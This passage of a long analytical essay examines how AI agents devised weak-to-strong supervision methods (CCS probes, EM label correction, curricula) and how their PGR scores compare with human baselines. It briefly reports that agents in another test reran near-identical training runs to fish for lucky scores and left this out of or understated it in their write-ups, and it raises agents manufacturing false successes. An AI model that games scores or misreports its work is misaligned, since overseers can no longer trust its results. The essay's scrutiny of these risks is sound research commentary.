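averaged over all the questions. The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the other term penalises indecision. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS sorts the answers into two groups without establishing which group is true. When Burns, Ye and colleagues measured accuracy, they used whichever assignment scored higher. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for a carefully calibrated prompt and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. Putting wrongly answered questions in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model didn't fall. *Cluster-norm for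 Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the direction CCS finds isn't always the truth, because some other prominent feature of the text may fit the loss just as well.

The agents' method adapts CCS to pairs of replies and then uses the probe to train the student:

1. The program shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders. Exactly one order has the better reply first, so the two orders play the part of "Yes" and "No". It trains a CCS probe on every layer of the model and keeps the one with the lowest loss.
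2. It fixes the probe's sign by choosing the assignment that agrees with the weak teacher on a majority of examples.
3. It weights each training example. If the probe and the teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a small number.
4. It draws a new training set in which examples with high weights appear more often, includes both orders of each pair, and trains the student on the teacher's labels for one pass.
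5. It adjusts the student further with an *evolution strategy*, which uses no labels.
6. It repeats all of this with 16 random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training) and combines the 16 students' predictions.

Agreement between the teacher and the probe helps determine the probe's sign and pick out more reliable labels. Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of examples and the probe on 75%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of examples and both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%, so they agree on 55%. With the probe's sign reversed, they would agree on only 45%, and over a few thousand examples chance would almost never hide that difference. Even a poor teacher can therefore identify the correct sign. Where the two agree, the label is right 45/55 = 82% of the time, which is better than either source alone. The gain shrinks if they make the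 same mistakes. For instance, if both favour long replies, their agreement on a long, bad reply is no evidence that it is good.

The evolution strategy works towards a different kind of agreement, between the student's answers to the same question in two orders. Let p be the student's probability that reply A is better when A comes first, and p′ its probability that B is better when B comes first. A student that judges only the replies should have p = 1 − p′. The *swap-consistency* score is

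c = 1 − |p − (1 − p′)|

and the program multiplies it by |2p − 1|, which is 0 for an undecided answer and 1 for a certain one. The average of this product over 200 random training examples is the student's *fitness*.

| Student's behaviour | p | p′ | Consistency c | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in both orders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leans towards whichever reply comes first | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
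| Always picks the reply that comes first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

To raise the fitness, the program adds a random change δ to some of the student's trainable weights and measures the fitness F⁺. It then subtracts the same change from the original weights and measures F⁻. The new weights are

θ ← θ + α · (F⁺ − F⁻) / 2σ · δ

where σ is the size of the random changes and α sets the length of the step. If adding δ gives a fitness of 0.42 and subtracting it gives 0.38, the weights move a little in the direction of δ. If the two are equal, they stay where they are. Many such steps move the student uphill without the program computing a gradient. The weights in question belong to LoRA, a common technique that fine-tunes a large model by training small matrices added to it, so the search covers far fewer numbers than the model's four billion parameters.

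The fitness doesn't depend on which reply is better. A student that always preferred the longer reply would score a perfect 1, and so would one that always preferred the worse reply. The refinement can help only if the student is already mostly right after its pass over the teacher's labels, and if becoming more consistent makes it rely on good criteria rather than bad ones. EleutherAI raises a similar worry that retraining a model many times on its own labels might make it follow whichever rule is most prominent in the model, even if that rule is unrelated to the task.

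Each student answers every test question in both orders, and the program averages the two answers. It then discards the highest and lowest 15% of the 16 students' predictions and averages the rest on a log-odds scale. Combining many models like this usually improves accuracy, regardless of the labels they were trained on. So some of the 0.93 comes from the averaging, unless the ceiling model also had 16 copies and answered in both orders.

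### EM posterior labels

The method with a PGR of 0.78 corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It treats the teacher as a *noisy channel*, a term from communication theory for a line that sometimes garbles a message. The true label is the message sent, and the teacher's label is the message received. Two probabilities describe the channel: the probability that the teacher chooses A when A is better (the *true-positive rate*) and the probability that it chooses A when B is better (the *false-positive rate*).

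The method also needs a *prior*, an estimate of which reply is better before taking the teacher's label into account. To get it, the program prompts the untrained strong model to choose between A and B, using, for example, three differently worded prompts with the replies in both orders, which gives six answers. It records the margin, log p(A) − log p(B), for each answer and uses the average to set the prior. An average of −0.85 corresponds to a 30% chance that A is better.

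Now suppose that the teacher chooses A. If its true-positive rate is 0.7 and its false-positive rate is 0.4, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is better | teacher chose A) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.49 ≈ 0.43

The teacher's vote raises the probability from 30% to 43%. The student therefore trains on a label that leans slightly towards B, although the teacher chose A. A more reliable teacher would have reversed the verdict, while an uninformative one would have changed nothing:

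| Teacher, having chosen A | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat reliable | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Very reliable | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chooses A 80% of the time regardless | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last two rows follow from the formula. If both rates equal some number t, the posterior is tp / (tp + t(1 − p)), and t cancels to leave the prior p. The same rule is easier to read in log-odds:

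log-odds of the posterior = log-odds of the prior + ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

For the somewhat reliable teacher, this is −0.85 + 0.56 = −0.29, which again corresponds to a probability of 43%. When the two rates are equal, the teacher's contribution is ln 1 = 0.

The program isn't given the teacher's error rates, and measuring them seems to require the true labels. The standard solution is *expectation-maximization* (EM), which alternates between estimating the true labels from the current error rates and estimating the error rates from the current label estimates. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) used EM in *Learning From Crowds* to train a classifier on medical images that several radiologists had labelled, in cases where only a biopsy could have shown who was right. They estimated the true-positive rate with a weighted count. Suppose that four comparisons have posterior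 probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 that A is better, and that the teacher chose A, B, A and B. The posteriors add up to 2.1 "A is better" cases, and the teacher chose A in 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 of them, so the estimated rate is 1.2 / 2.1 = 0.57. The same calculation for the "B is better" cases gives a false-positive rate of (0.1 + 0.7) / 1.9 = 0.42. These rates produce new posteriors, which produce new rates, and so on.

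Raykar and colleagues assumed that an annotator is equally reliable on every image, and admitted that this isn't quite true, since some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion. The agents' method drops the assumption. Its error rates depend on four features of each example: the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average margin, how much that margin varies between prompts, and whether teacher and strong model agree. The program fits this dependence by making the teacher's actual labels as probable as possible, with

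P(teacher chooses A) = true-positive rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

for each example. It then computes the posteriors, adjusts how sharp they are, and runs two rounds of EM. In each round it trains the student on the posteriors, uses the student's predictions to estimate the channel again, and recomputes the posteriors. By then the student should be a better source than the untrained model was. At test time only the student is left, answering in the ordinary way.

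The agreement feature looks risky because it depends on the teacher's label, which the channel is supposed to explain. The fit can make the observed labels more probable by treating the teacher as right when it agrees with the strong model and wrong when it disagrees. Bayes' rule would then favor the strong model's label every time. The pseudocode doesn't show how far the fitted channel goes in this direction. Even without the feature, the method can only assess the teacher by comparing it with the strong model, so a consistent bias in the strong model will look like unreliability in the teacher.

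Most of the design closely resembles earlier work. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) addressed the case where each example has only one label, as it does with a single weak teacher. Ordinary EM starts from a majority vote, so with one label per example it estimates that every annotator is perfect. Khetan and colleagues instead trained a model on the noisy labels, treated its predictions as provisional truth, estimated each annotator's errors from the disagreements, and retrained the model on the posteriors. This works if the model learns the general pattern without memorising the wrong labels, because an annotator who guesses will then disagree with it far more often than a careful one. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Noise Modeling Network* (2020) had already made the errors depend on the input, as the agents' method does, using a neural network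 inside an EM procedure. The agents' version differs mainly in starting from the predictions of a large pretrained model rather than those of a model trained on the noisy labels.

### Selecting and softening the teacher's labels

The other three methods are closer to ordinary training on weak labels. They change which of the teacher's labels the student sees, the order it sees them in, or how much each one counts.

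*Overlap density* (PGR 0.75) takes its name from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024). Shin and colleagues suppose that an example can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. For example, a reply might insult the user and also contain a subtle factual error. The teacher marks it as the worse reply because of the insult. The student is trained on this label and, because the reply also contains the error, may learn that errors make a reply worse. It can then apply this to polite replies that contain errors, where the teacher would be guessing. Examples with both patterns are the *overlap*, and Shin and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong training succeeds when the data contains enough of them.

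To find the overlap, Shin and colleagues first set aside the examples on which the teacher had low confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern. Among the rest, they looked for examples whose representations were similar, as measured by an inner product, to those of the examples set aside. In experiments with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student, the student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap examples. With too few, it could fall below the teacher's. Shin and colleagues also used the measure to choose between data sources, sampling more from whichever seemed to have the most overlap.

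The agents' method computes something else. It represents each training example by its embedding, a list of numbers taken from one layer of the untrained strong model, and adds up four scores:

- how well a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the teacher's label from the embedding
- what share of the nearest examples have the same weak label
- how close those nearest examples are
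- how near the teacher's confidence is to a target of about 89%, because very confident labels may reflect a superficial cue and very uncertain ones are mostly noise.

The method keeps the better-scoring half of the data, balanced between the two classes, and trains the student on the teacher's labels for that half. This selects labels that fit the way the strong model already organises the data, and no step searches for examples with a hard pattern.

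This should remove mistakes that follow no pattern the strong model can represent, such as a label that differs from all of its neighbours. It is much less effective against systematic mistakes. If the teacher always prefers longer replies and the strong model's embeddings encode length, the wrong labels will be easy to predict and will match their neighbours. The mistakes that remain are the ones the strong model can represent, which are also the ones a student inherits in Li and Cai's theory.

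EleutherAI's filtering experiments in 2024 used similar classifiers, a logistic one and one based on the 50 nearest neighbours, but mostly did worse than plain training. The agents' method discards half of the data instead of a tenth, combines more signals, and works on chat preferences, where plain training leaves more of the gap to recover. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

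The *minimum-description-length curriculum* (PGR 0.68) is the simplest of the five. The student first trains for two passes on the half of the data about which the teacher is most confident, then for three passes on all of the data at half the learning rate. This gives the confident labels more influence. If the effect of a pass is proportional to its learning rate, each confident label has a weight of 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, compared with 1.5 for each of the others. The student also learns from the labels most likely to be right before training on the doubtful ones.

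The name refers to a principle for choosing between explanations of data. The best model H of some data x is the one that minimises

L(H) − log P(x | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and the other term is the number needed to write down the data with the model's help. A regular pattern is worth storing in the model because it shortens the description of many examples, whereas random mistakes have to be listed one by one. The agent reasoned that confident labels contain more of the regular pattern. Its program never computes a description length, though, and what remains is selection by confidence, which was already one of the baselines that the human researchers had tuned. The difference is that the baseline throws the uncertain labels away for good.

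Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested a similar idea on the same kind of data at about the same time. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, they had small models label which of two replies people would prefer, then trained larger models on those labels. Training on only the most confident 30% of the labels worked better than training on all of them or on human labels. Their full method keeps every label but weights it by 2p − 1, where p is the teacher's probability for the reply it prefers, so a label at 55% gets a weight of 0.1 and one at 90% gets 0.8. They measured success by whether a separate reward model preferred the trained model's replies, so their figures can't be converted into PGR, but the results make it more believable that confidence alone can produce a large gain.

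*Epiplexity smoothing* (PGR 0.62) starts by replacing the teacher's labels. The program splits the data into two halves, trains the strong model on the weak labels of one half, and has it label the other, then does the reverse. Each example's new label comes from a model that wasn't trained on the old label and so couldn't have memorised it. EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its own training data, but without this separation, and found no consistent improvement.

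Next, the program trains a fresh model on the new labels and records how far the loss on each example falls between the first time the model sees it and the last. The agent interpreted a large fall as a sign that the example contains something learnable, and a fall near zero as a sign of noise. The 60% of examples with the largest falls keep their labels. The program moves the rest towards 0.5, with the largest changes at the bottom of the ranking. If r is an example's rank from 0 to 1 and the smoothing follows a simple square, as the pseudocode suggests, then

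new label = (1 − ε) × old label + ε × 0.5, where ε = (1 − r/0.4)²

An example ranked at 0.2 has ε = 0.25, so a label of 0.9 becomes 0.8. For the lowest-ranked example, ε is 1 and the label becomes 0.5. The final student trains on all the examples.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term *epiplexity* three months before Anthropic's results appeared. Epiplexity builds on the same two-part description as the curriculum. It is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data, among all programs that can run within a fixed time limit. This length measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract. The bits left over are randomness, as far as that observer can tell. A page of random characters has almost no epiplexity, because no program describes it better than a very short one that treats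 every character as equally likely.

The agents' quantity shares its name and some of its intuition with epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues define for a whole dataset and not for a single example. Their simplest estimate adds up how far the loss is above its final value over the course of training. They measure the loss on each item before the model trains on it, so memorising an item doesn't help. The agents' version compares the loss before and after training, so it counts memorisation as learning. For example, if the loss on an easy, correctly labelled example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the loss on a mislabelled one falls from 2.0 to 0.5 because the model has memorised it, the mislabelled example scores 15 times as high. Replacing the labels beforehand presumably removes many such cases, and may account for more of the method's success than the score does.

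### How much comes from the teacher

| Method | PGR | What comes from the weak teacher | What comes from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | The sign of the probe, and the labels for one training pass | The probe's answers, which decide the weights, and the fitness |
| EM posterior labels | 0.78 | One piece of evidence about each example | The prior for each example, and the standard for judging the teacher |
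| Overlap density | 0.75 | All the labels | The choice of which half to keep |
| Description-length curriculum | 0.68 | All the labels and their order | Only what the student knows from pretraining |
| Epiplexity smoothing | 0.62 | The labels that the process starts from | The replacement labels and the amount of smoothing |

The two methods with the highest scores make the most direct use of the strong model's existing knowledge, so PGR here may measure elicitation more than learning from weak supervision. For example, if the teacher were uninformative, the EM method's posterior would equal its prior, and the student would train on the strong model's own answers, averaged over several prompts. If those answers were good enough, PGR would still be high even though the teacher had contributed nothing.

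Wen and colleagues deliberately allow methods that don't use the teacher. This is a reasonable way to define the task, because someone supervising a system more capable than themselves wants it to do its best, even if it needs little help. The strong model's best answers were also hard to elicit. Two of the baselines relied on the strong model's answers, and most baselines scored only about 0.2. The agents' methods scored much higher with the same model.

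The curriculum is also evidence against the strongest form of the objection. The teacher provides every label, the strong model plays no part in selecting or correcting them, and the method still scores 0.68, almost three times the best human result. The student could beat its teacher only because of what it learned in pretraining, so this is also elicitation in the broad sense, but here the teacher's labels elicit that knowledge.

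An experiment could measure the teacher's contribution directly by replacing its labels with coin flips and running each method again. The curriculum, overlap density and epiplexity smoothing would have nothing to learn from and should fall to about 50% accuracy, which is a negative PGR. The CCS method would have no way to choose the probe's sign, and a probe that is right 75% of the time is right only 25% of the time with its sign reversed. The EM method might lose very little. Making the teacher gradually worse would show how strongly each method depends on it. Wen and colleagues report no such test, so the table shows how the methods are built but not how many points of PGR each source contributes.

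The distinction matters most when the strong model is superhuman, which is the situation the experiment is meant to imitate. Elicitation works when the answer people want is prominent in the strong model. A superhuman model might represent both which reply is better and which one a human rater would choose. CCS and swap-consistency can't distinguish these two judgements, because neither judgement changes when the replies are swapped. The chat data can't fully separate them either, because the true labels in HelpSteer are human judgements, so a method that elicited the strong model's prediction of human opinion would get a perfect score. Methods that rely on the strong model's own answers also need those answers to be good, and one such method failed on the coding data, where the answers were much weaker.

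### How new the ideas are

Wen and colleagues call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple but describe a few as "alien", giving overlap density as their example. That is an odd choice, because Shin and colleagues had published the concept under the same name more than a year earlier, and EleutherAI had already filtered weak labels with two of the method's four signals. The other methods have equally clear precedents in CCS, EM for noisy labels, selection by confidence and epiplexity. The earlier papers don't combine these ideas the way the agents did. Burns, Ye and colleagues' version of CCS uses no labels and leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas the agents used CCS to weight a teacher's labels and then changed the student's weights to make its answers more consistent.

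Most machine-learning research combines known parts, so it takes little away from the agents that they did the same. It does suggest that the researchers were surprised mainly that the ideas worked. They say they had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail. The people who wrote the agents' research directions may also deserve some credit for the ideas. Anthropic has published those directions along with the code, so readers can compare them with the finished methods.

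The methods' borrowed names make them harder to understand than anything strange in the methods themselves. Overlap density doesn't use Shin and colleagues' definition of overlap, the description-length curriculum computes no description length, and the epiplexity score can reward memorisation, which the original measure avoids. A reader who trusted the names would think that a published theory explained why each method works. The pseudocode is a better guide to how they work, and testing each method with one component removed at a time would be better still.

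Wen and colleagues say that they can still understand everything the agents propose, and that checking a method takes them far less time than inventing it would have. They doubt that this will last. They expect that if developers reward agents only for the score, some methods will eventually be very hard to verify, and that science could turn into hill-climbing without understanding. Anthropic's announcement calls this prospect "alien science." Wen and colleagues suggest also training the agents for legibility, so that people can follow their methods.

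## Measuring how large the gain was

Two researchers on Wen's team spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. The team then started nine agents from that point. After another five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The run cost about $18,000 in model usage and computing time, or $22 per agent-hour.

The team without separate research directions had no hints about where to look and finished a little below 0.69. It achieved up to 0.46 of the 0.74 rise, or roughly 60%. The gain also doesn't depend on one lucky submission, because the lowest-scoring of the five methods described in the previous section still reached 0.62.

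### From PGR to accuracy

A rise of 0.74 in PGR means accuracy rose by 0.74 times the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling. Wen and colleagues' write-up gives PGRs but not the accuracies used to calculate them. Anyone can measure those by retraining the models with the released code and data. The gaps in this table are illustrative.

| Gap between teacher and ceiling | Humans' gain over the teacher | Agents' gain over the teacher | Agents' lead over humans | Agents' distance from the ceiling |
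|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2.3 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 0.3 |
| 20 points | 4.6 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 0.6 |
| 30 points | 6.9 | 29.1 | 22.2 | 0.9 |

Any of these would be a large improvement. With a 20-point gap and a ceiling of 80%, the human-tuned student gets 354 of every 1,000 questions wrong, the agents' student gets 206 wrong, and a student trained on true labels gets 200 wrong. The researchers chose the two models partly because the gap between them was substantial, so the 10-point row probably understates the improvement.

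Both headline scores come from a test that mixes in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions, and a single score for the mixture can hide a weakness on one kind. Suppose half the questions are of each kind, and the gap is 30 points in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution. A method with a PGR of 1.10 in-distribution and 0.58 out-of-distribution closes 33 + 5.8 = 38.8 of the 40 points, so its overall PGR is 0.97. Such experiments should report the two scores separately.

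### How precise a PGR is

PGR is calculated from three measured accuracies, and an error in any of them changes it. For small errors, differentiating the definition gives

error in PGR ≈ (method's error / G) − PGR × (ceiling's error / G) − (1 − PGR) × (teacher's error / G)

where G is the gap. An error in the method's accuracy always counts in full. The other two errors share a weight of 1 between them, in a proportion that depends on the score. For a method near 0, the teacher's accuracy matters and the ceiling's hardly does, while for a method near 1 it is the other way round.

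The next table shows the effect of one-point errors when the measured accuracies are 60% for the teacher and 80% for the ceiling.

| If the true values are | Humans' PGR | Agents' PGR |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| 1 point higher for the method | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| 1 point higher for the ceiling | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 1 point higher for the teacher | 0.19 | 0.97 |

One source of error is the limited number of test questions. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of

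√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points. Dividing by the 20-point gap gives an error of about 0.06 in PGR from the method's accuracy alone. The ceiling's accuracy has a similar error, and if the two are independent, the total for a PGR of 0.97 is about 0.09.

The true figure is probably smaller, because the two models answer the same questions and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The error depends on how often only one of the models is right. If that happens on 10% of questions, the difference in accuracy between the models has a standard error of √(0.1 / 1,000) = 0.01, which is 1 point of accuracy or 0.05 of PGR. In this example, a PGR of 0.97 is only 0.6 points below the ceiling, so a test of 1,000 questions can't distinguish it from a PGR of 1. Separating the two by even two standard errors would take about 11,000 questions.

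The difference between the agents' and the humans' scores does not have this problem. With the same illustrative numbers and independent errors, the difference is 0.74, about six times its standard error of about 0.12.

Training adds error that a longer test can't reduce. Two students trained by the same method from different random seeds will differ a little in accuracy, and so will two ceiling models. If the only ceiling run is a point too low, every method near the top will look about 0.05 better than it is. Experimenters who expect scores near 1 should therefore train the ceiling model several times and use the average, rather than measure the teacher more precisely, which would barely improve the estimate.

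Wen and colleagues report standard errors for the baselines but not for the 0.97. That score is also the highest of a great many noisy scores, and picking the highest inflates it further.

### Whether the human comparison is fair

The human score of 0.23 measures how well existing methods work after a week of tuning. Two researchers might have scored higher if they had tried to invent a better method, as the agents were free to do.

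The two researchers also co-wrote the study. They knew the problem well, which should have helped them. But people tuning a baseline for their own system to beat have less reason to work for the last few points than people trying to get the highest score. Nothing suggests that they held back, but a reader can't check how hard they tried.

The two people also had much less time than the agents. If they worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The agents also benefited from that work, because they started with working code for the human baselines. On Anthropic's graph of the search, the agents' progress begins at the human score. The agents could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked, and each had a research direction written by a person.

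A fairer comparison would use several researchers with no stake in the result. They would get the same starting code, research directions, computing budget and number of scored submissions as the agents, and the same freedom to invent methods. Each side would submit one finished method for a test on new data. The comparison should also include several human teams and several agent teams, since a single team's score may depend heavily on one good idea.

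Time and money are harder to equalise. The agents' 800 hours equal 20 forty-hour weeks for one person. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, $18,000 would pay for 180 hours of a researcher's work, before computing costs. Two people working eight-hour days for the same five days would put in only 80 hours. Humans might win with 800 hours and lose with 80, so the most informative result would be curves showing how PGR rises with hours of work, money and calendar time.

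*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to comparing humans and models under equal conditions, though on a different set of problems. The benchmark has eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, each with a fixed research problem. The human or model being tested designs the experiments, and the same coding agent always carries them out, so programming skill doesn't affect the score. An attempt ends after 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or 120 hours of calendar time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard to beat. This makes the standard demanding and keeps one expert's poor attempt from skewing the comparison.

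### Why cost and speed may matter more

A laboratory that wants a better training method may not care whether the comparison was fair. Wen and colleagues argue that alignment research has more promising directions than people to work on them, and that working on well-specified problems takes researchers' time away from vaguer ones that need human judgement. If $18,000 and five days produce a new method, it matters less whether two people could have found it in five months.

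Adding agents is also easier than adding researchers. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours. This is optimistic for research in which each experiment builds on the last. A chain of 45 two-hour training runs takes 90 hours, however many agents are available. Extra agents can explore more chains at once, but even the nine agents on the undirected team crowded into a few kinds of method.

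The $18,000 price is also incomplete. It is roughly the cost of 800 hours at $22 an hour, so it covers only one team's run. It excludes the undirected team, the many development runs, and the human work of building the testbeds and checking the agents' results for cheating. Much of that work would not need repeating for a second search on the same testbed, so $18,000 is a better guide to the cost of the next run than of this project.

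A fair comparison matters more to someone forecasting when AI systems will be able to do alignment research without people. 0.23 is a weak reference point for that purpose. It is more useful to compare against many researchers' own ideas, as Chen and colleagues' August project did with 28 researchers.

### A harder comparison

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents did far worse. The test, InnovationEval, measures whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published and the model has never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours each, with no internet access.

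The score works much like PGR, with the existing method in place of the weak teacher and SDPO in place of the ceiling. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and left out improvements that didn't come from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

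When Fable 5 and Sol stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Neither was fully candid about these reruns in its write-up. Fable 5 had described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all such work carefully, which reduces the human time saved.

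Fable 5 and Sol are newer than the Claude Opus 4.6 agents that reached 0.97, so weaker models can't explain the difference. The choice of human baseline explains more of it. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it was a successful invention, whereas the human score of 0.23 came from a week of tuning existing methods. Epoch AI's agents would have looked better against two researchers tuning older methods for a week, and Wen and colleagues' agents might have looked worse against the best new weak-to-strong method that any human team could invent. Epoch AI's agents also had less room for improvement, because they started from a method that was already strong, while the best tuned method in the Anthropic experiment left 77% of the gap open.

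InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention, so 15% may not be typical. Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still didn't match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

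Agents have also struggled with research questions that have no single score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. A related post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, warns against predicting the automation of AI research from benchmarks on which success is easy to verify. Success is easy to verify in weak-to-strong supervision as Wen and colleagues set it up.

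### Whether many cheap experiments can replace research taste

A common objection to automated research is that models lack *research taste*, a sense of which ideas are likely to work. Anthropic replies that they may not need it, because agents that run experiments cheaply enough could "brute force" their way to what a researcher with excellent taste would have found. Wen and colleagues add that if taste means only choosing directions that turn out well, a diverse set of attempts may substitute for it.

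An agent can make up for a lower success rate by trying more ideas, if each try is cheap enough. Suppose 20% of an expert's ideas succeed, compared with 2% of an agent's. An expert who tries five ideas has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one success. The agent needs 55 tries for the same chance, and 100 tries give it an 87% chance. If each try takes two hours at $22 an hour, 55 tries cost about $2,400, which is less than most laboratories would pay for a week of an expert's time.

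The calculation assumes that the ideas are different from one another. If the agent's 100 tries are variations on ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, its chance of a success falls from 87% to 18%. A lack of variety may have held back the undirected team. In this case people supplied the variety, and running more experiments did not fully replace it.

The agents' successes give Anthropic's argument some support. Many came in directions the researchers had expected to fail, so researchers who followed their own taste would have missed them. But 800 hours allows only about 400 two-hour training runs, too few to search blindly through all the ways of training a student. The agents also tested their assumptions with small experiments, read the results and dropped ideas that looked bad. Sherburn counts designing experiments and interpreting their results as part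 of research taste. By that definition, the agents already had some taste and did more than "brute force" suggests.

Sherburn's results suggest that newer models have a good deal of this kind of taste. *TasteVal* measures it by how much compute a researcher needs to match an expert's score. A researcher who needs half as much as the expert gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. The estimated speed of progress depends heavily on the measure. The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of recent acceleration.

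Models are much worse at judging an idea before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Scores from researchers outside that discussion matched these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time and the worst 41%, while guessing would give 50%.

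With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 was barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, though they are among the strongest models on general agent tests.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that on same-question pairs, models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question, although the instructions warned against this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but an agent deciding what to try next also has to choose between several ideas for one problem.

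The human comparison in *TASTE* is also uneven, but it favours the humans, because the researchers discussed the proposals and the models did not. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In the online comments, one of the paper's authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. A commenter calculated that the researchers took only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that both they and the models could have done better with more time.

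A more fundamental problem with using these results against Anthropic's argument is that the correct answers in *TASTE* are researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so a model that correctly recognised a promising but unfashionable idea would lose points for it. Some of the weak-to-strong agents' successes came from ideas of this kind.

The same author distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify, and puts Wen and colleagues' experiment in the easy category. How well one carries over to the other is uncertain. Most of the evidence fits this distinction. Agents did well on weak-to-strong supervision and *TasteVal*, where experiments produce scores, and badly on open-ended questions and untested proposals. InnovationEval fits less well, because its agents found almost nothing despite having a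 clear measure of success and a large budget.

Experiments are also cheap only when the models are small. *TastyBench*, another project on measuring research taste, argues that taste multiplies the value of computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from each hour of computing. This matters little at $44 a try. If a try cost $44,000, the agent in the earlier example would need $2.4 million for its 55 attempts, while the expert would have the same chance of success for $220,000. An agent with poor taste could therefore be worth using for research on a four-billion-parameter student but too expensive for research on the largest models, unless what it learns from small models also holds for large ones.

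When agents try many ideas, the test that picks out the successes also needs to be more accurate. Suppose again that 2% of an agent's ideas work, and that 5% of the useless ones look successful by luck. Out of 100 ideas, on average two will work and about five will only appear to, so most of the apparent successes will be useless. This is one reason evaluation may become the bottleneck, as Wen and colleagues expect. Agents that can see their scores may also learn to produce false successes on purpose, which is a worse problem than luck.

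## Finding the shortcuts that inflate the score

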